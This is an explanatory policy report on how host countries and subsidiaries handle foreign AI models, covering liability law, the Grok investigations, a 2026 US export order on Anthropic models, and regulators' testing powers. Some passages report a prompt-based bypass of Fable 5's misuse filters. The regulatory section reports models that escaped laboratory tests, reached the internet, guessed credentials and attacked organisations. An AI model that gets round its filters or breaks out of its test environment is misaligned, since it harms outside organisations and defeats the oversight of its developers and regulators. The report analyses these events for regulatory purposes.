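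The representative's strongest power is to resign. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and inform the authorities. An independent representative that did this would lose one client, but a subsidiary would be reporting the parent that appoints its directors, so a regulator should not expect many such reports from subsidiaries.

### Liability for defective software

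People injured by a product can sue for compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this right to software. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, so neither the old directive nor the new one covered products launched that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

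The injured person does not have to sue the manufacturer before turning to a European company.

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a software developer | Wherever it is based |
| Maker of a defective component, such as an underlying AI model | Alongside the manufacturer, if the manufacturer controlled its integration |
| Importer and authorised representative | Alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU |
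| Warehousing and delivery company | If there is no importer or representative in the EU |
| Distributor | If no liable EU company can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

Companies liable for the same damage can each be required to pay all of it and then recover money from the others under national law. If a court awards €400,000 for an injury caused by a defective AI model from an American laboratory, the injured person could collect the full amount from the laboratory's European representative, which would then have to seek repayment from the laboratory. The representative may therefore have to pay for damage the model causes, even though the Commission cannot fine it for the laboratory's breaches of the AI Act.

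The directive would do little to help the Irish bank's customers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of personal data files, but not a wrongly refused loan.

A hospital patient has a stronger claim. Suppose an American hospital group develops a sepsis alarm and supplies it to its Irish hospital, where the alarm misses a case and the patient dies. The family could sue the American parent as the manufacturer. But the Irish hospital only uses the software, so it is probably not an importer. Unless the parent has a European representative, there may be nobody in the EU to sue under the directive. The family could still sue the hospital for medical negligence.

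A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard if the evidence is at a foreign headquarters. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply. A subsidiary that never received the model's documentation has little to disclose. But courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

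A parent that keeps central control of model updates also remains liable for them. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

### When a parent owes its own duty of care

Owning a subsidiary does not make a parent liable for the harm the subsidiary does, but English courts have held that a parent can owe its own duty of care to people affected by the subsidiary's work. The clearest example is *Chandler v Cape* (2012), in which the Court of Appeal held a parent liable to a subsidiary's former employee who had developed asbestosis. The parent knew more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos and should have foreseen that the subsidiary would rely on that knowledge.

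In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a British mining company and its Zambian subsidiary over pollution from a copper mine. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in England. It held that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity. Group guidelines could create a duty if they contained systematic errors that a subsidiary implemented as a matter of course. A parent could also owe a duty if it published statements that it supervised its subsidiaries, even if it did not.

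*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) concerned oil pollution in Nigeria. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against Shell's parent company, partly because it thought that group-wide policies could not create a duty. The Supreme Court rejected that view and let the claim proceed. In both *Okpabi* and *Vedanta*, it decided only that the villagers had an arguable case. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and in 2025 the High Court was still deciding preliminary questions in the Shell case.

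No court appears to have applied these rulings to an AI system, but their reasoning fits a group's model unusually well. A scoring model is a group policy written into software, which subsidiaries apply automatically to every applicant. Headquarters knows more about the design than the subsidiary does and expects the subsidiary to rely on that knowledge. A parent that promises on its website to oversee AI responsibly throughout the group gives claimants more evidence.

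The main obstacle for borrowers refused by the scoring model is that their losses are purely financial. English courts are much more reluctant to award negligence damages for such losses than for the injuries and the damage to land and water in the mining and oil cases. The borrowers would therefore have a weak claim against the American bank, while the hospital patient's family would have a much stronger claim.

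These rulings also give parents a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' decisions, because a parent that lets each subsidiary accept, adapt or reject its model is less exposed to liability than one that imposes it. This is good for local control if the subsidiaries really have that choice. If a parent grants the choice in a policy but overrules subsidiaries that use it, the courts should look at what happened in practice, as the Supreme Court did in both cases.

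### Which company regulators pursued over Grok

xAI develops Grok, a chatbot and image generator, in the United States. The social network X, which has belonged to the same group as xAI since 2025, offers Grok to its users. An Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, runs X in Europe. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), users discovered in January 2026 that Grok could turn ordinary photographs of real people, reportedly including children, into sexualised images.

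| Authority | Company it addressed | Law |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | X's Irish company | Data protection |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | X | Online safety |
| Britain's Information Commissioner | X's Irish company and xAI | Data protection |
| California's attorney general | xAI | Consumer protection and laws on sexual images |

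All five regulators opened their investigations in January or February 2026. The platform regulators investigated X because their laws cover the service that distributes the images. The Irish data regulator investigated the local company because that company is responsible under EU law for European users' data. Only the British data regulator named both the local company and the American developer. The choice of company determines whose documents and decisions the regulator examines first, but it does not establish which company was at fault.

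A local regulator can still influence how a foreign developer trains its model by controlling the data, without having to examine the model. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X's Irish company from using European users' posts to train Grok, and the company agreed to stop. In November 2026 the regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people collected by Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relayed a Politico report.

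Another Irish case shows how a regulator might look beyond the local company. Ireland's media regulator is investigating how X handles users' complaints, a matter separate from Grok, and Elon Musk has asked the High Court to halt the investigation. The court heard in June 2026 that the regulator believes Musk has "decisive influence" over X, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026). The fine could reach 6 percent of turnover. EU competition law uses the same idea to hold parents responsible for subsidiaries they control, and presumes decisive influence when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares.

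The EU also changed the AI Act in response to image tools of this kind. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Act has since 2 December 2026 prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, while a deployer breaks it only by using the system to make such material. If the American company xAI is the provider and X's Irish company is only a deployer, xAI is responsible for missing safeguards.

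The July 2026 amendment also put both companies under one supervisor in cases like this. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority over an AI system if companies in the same group developed the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. Its authority covers the provider and any deployers in the same group, with some exceptions where specialised national regulators are responsible. The American bank's assistant uses another company's model, so national authorities would supervise its use in Ireland.

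## The United States cuts off foreign access to frontier models, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two frontier models, and their developer switched both off for everyone the same night. Any subsidiary that ran a service on either one had to replace the model or stop the service. Most rules on models concern whether a model works well, but a subsidiary also has to answer to its regulator and customers if the model becomes unavailable.

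### Mythos Preview, April to early June

On 7 April Anthropic, an American AI laboratory, announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), the company did not release the model to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and Google, so that they could repair their systems first.

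The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Yet the Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). On 15 July Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access and that "we are not the deciders as to who has access". Another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was already trying out the model in May, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026).

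JPMorgan could therefore search its own systems with Mythos, which the Federal Reserve had never tried. If a host supervisor had asked the Federal Reserve what Mythos meant for an American bank's subsidiary, the Federal Reserve would have had to rely on other people's accounts of the model.

Foreign banks and governments waited too. In mid-April Anthropic planned to give British banks access to Mythos within a week, but they still had none about six weeks after the model first caused concern. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing but there seemed to be a political hold-up, according to Arizona Digital Free Press' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says*. The European Central Bank and euro-area finance ministers also demanded access, because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use and no European institution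 could see the findings.

In early June Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme. It also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but an ENISA source said this was not yet confirmed, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

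Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (Bloomberg, reproduced in News Times, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

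Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

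The law firm called the use of these powers unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, including American allies. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had also advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A Fable 5 customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never the weights. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A company generally has to obey an order while a court considers it, so a lawsuit would probably not have kept a subsidiary's service running.

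The government had learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. With particular prompts, they got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called this narrow and minor and complained that the letter gave no details. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

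Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The department therefore did not have to ask bank supervisors which services depended on the models. Since 1975 the Basel Committee has worked out when home and host supervisors should consult each other, but its agreements do not cover trade ministries. The PRA could therefore first learn of such an order from the news, even if it had a good relationship with the Federal Reserve.

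### Who lost access and who got it back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". The list had more than 100 American companies and institutions, including government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

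| User | After 12 June | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Some early testers of Mythos Preview | Kept the preview | Not affected by the order |
| Listed American organisations | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Fable 5 customers in all countries | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 from 1 July |
| Foreign members of Project Glasswing | No Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |
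| ENISA | An offer it could not take up | Mythos 5 around September |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, had confirmed they kept access to Mythos Preview. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so whether an organisation kept access depended on which version it had.

When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer and did not receive the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI safety institute did not receive version 5.1 either.

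### Foreign subsidiaries and foreign staff of American groups

The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, and any entity not incorporated in the United States, according to the Harvard Law Review. A British subsidiary is therefore a foreign person even if an American bank owns all its shares. A London branch is part of the American bank, so it is probably not a foreign person, but London is a destination outside the United States. The 12 June order covered both the subsidiary and the branch.

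The exemption of 26 June may have treated branches and subsidiaries differently. Under the text that Axios quoted, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to listed entities "and their foreign national employees". If an American bank was on the list, a British citizen working in its London branch would seem to qualify as the bank's employee. Someone doing the same job for its London subsidiary works for a different company, and would qualify only if the list included the subsidiary or the department treated the whole group as one entity. No published account settles whether either condition was met.

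An order like the one of 12 June can also interrupt a subsidiary's service by restricting foreign staff at headquarters. If two of the five engineers who maintain an assistant in the United States are Indian citizens without permanent residence, they would have to stop working on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could access the models, including indirectly through internal tools.

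### The British subsidiary's assistant

Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the United States cut off foreign access, so a cautious bank would still have been using an older model, and its British subsidiary's customer assistant would have been unaffected. But Greenberg Traurig warned that some systems adopt a supplier's latest model automatically. If the American bank had set up the assistant that way, the assistant would have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost access on the night of 12 to 13 June, London time.

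If the assistant stopped, the subsidiary would have had to answer its customers some other way for 18 days, or about 9,900 conversations at a rate of 200,000 a year. If each took a member of staff ten minutes, the subsidiary would have needed about 1,640 hours of work, equal to 18 people working full-time on the 12 working days in that period.

The American bank would more likely have switched the assistant to another model. Its London subsidiary would then have been serving customers with a model it had not tested and might not have known about. One person needs about 11 working days to grade 500 answers twice, so the subsidiary would have finished checking the substitute just before Fable 5 came back.

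Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 before restoring access. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops a larger number of harmless requests. It passes whatever it stops to an older model, Opus 4.8. Most of the harmless requests are for coding and debugging, which few bank customers ask for, but a customer who asked about a security fault in the bank's app might now get an answer from Opus 4.8. The subsidiary would therefore have had to test the assistant again.

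The subsidiary could fairly tell the PRA that it could not have prevented the order. It would have a weaker excuse for having no plan, since the PRA fined TSB for relying too much on a supplier whose work TSB could have questioned. The plan needs a tested fallback, and someone in London with the authority to switch to it on a Friday night. A parent that wants to help can't do much if its own government forbids it, and New Zealand already requires its large banks to be able to provide basic services without their parents.

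The American bank had a strong incentive to restore the assistant in June because its own customers had lost it too. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American customers might have kept the assistant while British customers lost it. A headquarters that gets 5 percent of its business from Britain would then have had far less reason to hurry. Better nationality checks would make an order like this less disruptive for the group but possibly worse for the subsidiary.

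### The American security argument

The government was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the models, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters, so anyone who fully defeats the filters has a powerful tool for attacking banks or power grids. Officials who hear of a way around the filters cannot immediately know how much of the filtering it defeats, and while the government can restore access after a false alarm, it cannot undo an attack.

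Later evidence suggests this was close to a false alarm. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration code as Fable 5. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and new filters extremely strong.

The argument justifies a short pause better than it justifies a ban on foreigners. A trick that gets past the filters works as well for an American criminal as for a British one. Nationality is a reasonable guide to who might work for a foreign intelligence service, but the order treated a fraud analyst in Manchester the same as a hostile intelligence officer. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

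### Reactions, and the case for a model nobody can withdraw

Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The paper says the episode confirmed European worries about depending on American AI, although American and European cybersecurity specialists still trusted each other. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. It also reported talk at the G7 summit of a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries. Such a scheme could leave a multinational group's subsidiaries in some countries without access to the group's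 best model.

Switching to another American laboratory offers limited protection. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI protect a subsidiary if either company has a technical failure, but a decision in Washington could affect both.

The alternative is a model whose developer publishes the weights. A subsidiary that runs a copy on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer, the parent or a foreign government withdraws support. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models on some benchmarks. The German Marshall Fund reported that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

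The difference in ability matters little for an assistant that answers questions about overdraft fees, but much more for the bank's security team, which has to find flaws before attackers who may have a better model. The subsidiary would also need hardware and people to run its copy, and would have to install corrections itself. Published weights do not reveal what was in the training data, and some boards and regulators will not accept a Chinese model in a bank. A European supplier such as France's Mistral would avoid the objection to Chinese models, but would still be foreign to a British subsidiary. The German Marshall Fund considers full technological sovereignty neither achievable nor a practical goal, and expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems first while businesses continue to use American ones.

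The British subsidiary probably needs only a smaller open-weight model, tested on the most common questions, as a backup for the group's assistant. Headquarters may offer to run one backup for all ten of its subsidiaries, which would be cheaper than running ten copies. But if it ran the backup on computers in the United States, one order could cut off both models, so the subsidiary should insist on a copy in Britain that its own staff can start.

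## What national regulators can demand of foreign frontier models, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026 the American government decided which foreigners could use two American models. The countries where those foreigners live have powers of their own. Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so their residents depend on a product whose makers and records are abroad. This puts their regulators in a similar position to a bank supervisor dealing with a foreign bank.

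A foreign bank needs a licence before it can open a subsidiary, and the host country can attach conditions to that licence. An AI laboratory in California, by contrast, can sell access to its model to customers in Dublin without owning anything in Ireland. The host country's main leverage over the laboratory is access to its market, so it can demand more if the laboratory would lose a lot by leaving.

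### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU has developers of its own, such as France's Mistral, but the most capable models used there are mainly built abroad. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, wherever the provider is based.

The AI Office normally starts with technical discussions with providers, and the European Commission describes formal powers as a reserve. If talks fail, the AI Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can then evaluate the model itself if the documents were insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as a major cyberattack or a loss of human control. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw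 the model from the EU. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding and close the case.

The European Commission can request much deeper access for an evaluation than the Irish subsidiary in the invented example could arrange. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request source code, weights, access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation. It can ask for every level of access that the laboratory's own employees have. The Commission can also make the laboratory switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the laboratory to learn the test questions and prepare the model for them.

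In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider broke the rules. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

Under Article 101, a laboratory that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also lose the European market. A company that earned nothing in Europe could ignore both threats, and Articles 92 and 93 do not let officials enter its offices.

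The Commission may also lack the people to use these powers, and a frontier model's weights are of little use to a regulator without staff who can run and study the model. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

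These powers would help the Irish subsidiary only indirectly. The Commission evaluates large-scale risks and compliance with the general-purpose rules, so it is unlikely to examine whether the assistant misquotes an overdraft fee. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a channel through which companies that build systems on a general-purpose model can report its provider. The American bank could use that channel because it built the assistant, but the Irish subsidiary only deploys the assistant and would probably have to persuade its parent to complain.

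### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first big test of these powers concerns models that escaped from laboratories' own tests. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

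Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information about security, safety and copyright. More than 30 providers received requests. Anthropic and OpenAI had already volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relayed a Euronews report. A company chooses what to include in a voluntary document, as TSB learned from the readiness letter it accepted from SABIS.

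On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the models broke into any organisation based in the EU.

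#### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. That definition poorly fits an agent that broke out of a simulated environment.

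The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with the main training run. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house. This matters for OpenAI because, according to its technical report, a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

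Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. That is the main difficulty for the Commission. It is reasonable to hold a laboratory to duties that began with training if it later releases the model, but much harder to say when those duties began if it never does. A laboratory could then use its most capable model in-house every day for research and face fewer European duties than it does for a weaker model it sells.

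The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be. The Commission also cannot count on receiving the reports that the Act requires. Soares reported that the Commission had admitted OpenAI failed to file a report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

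Even if the Commission wins the argument, it may struggle to find a useful penalty. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit would prefer measures that prevent the next incident, such as limits on internet access until a laboratory has fixed its safety problems. When New Zealand's Reserve Bank revoked ANZ's permission to use its operational risk model, ANZ had to hold more capital from then on, whereas a laboratory would lose no European revenue by withdrawing a model that was never on sale.

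A quick result is also unlikely. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against several large platforms but imposed no fines in the first year.

### What Britain, the United States, South Korea and China can demand

**Britain** relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release if their developers agree. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so a developer can refuse, limit the testing time or withhold particular information. Voluntary testing does let a company share an unreleased model without first arguing about whether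 the law covers it. But the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 and could not legally require access to it.

Britain is an unusual host country because Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. A British AI law would therefore have a large local company to regulate, as the Prudential Regulation Authority does with a foreign-owned bank. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement before introducing such a law, despite pressure from Parliament.

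**The United States** is the home country of most frontier developers, but it is a host country for Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models' weights are public, so the centre could run them on its own computers without asking the company. When testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models used for comparison.

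DeepSeek could not refuse this test, but the centre learned nothing from the company about its training data or its plans. A host government also cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. The American government could forbid its own employees to use DeepSeek, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

**South Korea's** AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires some foreign companies with no Korean address to appoint a domestic representative. The rule applies to companies with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won a year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's safety results to the science ministry, which can demand documents and order the company to correct a breach.

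Korean law differs from the EU's in a way that matters to subsidiaries, because it treats a representative's breach of its duties as the foreign company's own. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine would hardly matter to a large laboratory, which would comply to stay on good terms with the ministry.

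Under rules in force since August 2023, **China** requires a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and they test the service themselves. The technical standard requires at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. It covers political content as well as discrimination and other harms, so it partly measures obedience to the state.

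A foreign developer can refuse China's demands by staying out of the country, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The rules also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. If the American bank in the example had a Chinese subsidiary, the subsidiary could not simply give Chinese customers the group's assistant. It would need a registered Chinese model and would have to validate it without much help from headquarters. BMW likewise chose a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, for the assistant in its Chinese cars.

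| Host | What the state can get | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, then any access up to that of the developer's employees | Only by risking a fine and the European market |
| Britain | Whatever the developer agrees to, often before release | Yes |
| United States, testing Chinese models | Published weights | Not after publication, but it can keep its next model private |
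| South Korea | A local representative, safety results and documents | At the cost of a small fine |
| China | An assessment, test access and explanations of data and algorithms | Only by staying out of the public market |

### What a bank's host has that an AI host lacks

A bank's host supervisor can require a foreign group to have a local licence, board and capital, and can write to the group's home supervisor. Some of these tools have closer counterparts in AI regulation than others.

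| What a bank's host can require | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A local licence | Chinese registration; EU powers to restrict or withdraw a model | Control over models with published weights |
| A local board | A representative in the EU or South Korea | Authority to refuse the developer's decisions |
| A named senior manager | Responsibilities that the developer assigns internally | A person whom the host can fine |
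| Local capital | None | Money in the country to pay for damage |
| Validation on local customers | Tests by the Commission or a national institute | Enough testers; a legal right to test in most countries |
| The ability to operate without the parent | Fallback duties on regulated users, such as banks | A duty on the developer |

Testing is the closest parallel between AI regulation and bank supervision. In some ways the Commission's powers exceed a bank supervisor's powers over a foreign parent, because the PRA can ask a British subsidiary for its parent's code but cannot demand it directly from the parent.

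Unlike a local board, which can refuse a harmful group policy, the developer's representative can object only by resigning.

Accountability within the developer is improving, although the host country does not choose who bears it. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the developer of a high-risk model must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) recommends ways of doing this. British rules similarly have banks assign responsibilities to named managers. The PRA could fine TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, because he held a regulated role in a British bank. The Commission can fine a laboratory for breaking the AI Act, but the Act gives it no similar power over the laboratory's head of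 safety.

AI regulation has no equivalent of the local capital that bank subsidiaries hold. Bank hosts wanted the subsidiary to hold 14 instead of 8 because help from abroad might not arrive, and an AI host has the same reason to worry. If a frontier model helped criminals shut down a country's hospitals, the government would have to pursue a foreign company for compensation, and the company's own country might not help. In theory a host could demand insurance or a deposit, but the amount would be hard to set. Bank supervisors can use decades of losses to estimate what a subsidiary needs, and even they argued over operational risk because huge losses are rare. There is almost no record of catastrophes caused by AI, so any figure would be close to a guess.

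New Zealand requires its large banks to be able to operate without their parent companies. This rule is easier to copy, but a host country can apply it only to the users of AI models, because it cannot make an American laboratory keep serving its residents after the US government has told it to stop. A host worried about losing access should therefore require hospitals, banks and other essential services to be able to operate without foreign-run models, and perhaps pay for shared computers on which they can run models with published weights.

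The largest gap is in home-country supervision. When the Federal Reserve examines an American bank, a British supervisor can ask what it found, but no American agency examines AI laboratories in the same way. Under the Basel Committee's 1992 standards, a host country that doubted the home supervisor was supposed to refuse the bank entry or supervise the local operation itself. Refusing entry to frontier models would deprive a country's businesses of the best tools, and few countries have the staff to supervise alone.

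### Colleges, recognition and certification

Governments could set up a supervisory college for each frontier developer, as bank supervisors did for BCCI in 1988. Regulators from the countries that use a developer's models most would meet regularly, share what they had learned and agree on questions for the company. The closest existing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among its members, and says it is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. Because a college would examine individual companies rather than methods, its members would have to exchange confidential findings about a firm that one of them may regard as a national asset.

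BCCI is also a warning, because its college did not stop the fraud. Without a competent home supervisor, a college has only its members' partial views of the company. The American government could join a college for OpenAI without committing itself to anything. Smaller host countries might not get a seat, a risk that the Basel Committee acknowledged for banks. Even so, a college would have helped in June 2026, because its members would have known whom to call in Washington and could have asked, before the order took effect, which public services would stop working.

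Recognition would go further, with one state accepting another's tests instead of repeating them. Christoph expects regulators elsewhere to build on the EU's work if its enforcement produces information they can reuse. The banking precedents suggest how to limit such reliance. Britain accepts some bank models that foreign regulators have approved, but caps how much of a group's lending those models can cover. A government could similarly accept a foreign test for low-stakes uses but require its own for, say, a model that will advise emergency doctors.

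A regulator relying on another country's tests should also check what they left out. A British team testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may never try it in Korean. If refusals work less well in Korean, the British result would overstate the model's safety in that language. Recognizing foreign tests makes most sense for abilities that change little between countries, such as finding flaws in widely used software, and least sense for safeguards, which depend on language and local law.

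In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or models, if their oversight met an agreed standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips from those states. The proposal drew on aviation and shipping bodies and on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering.

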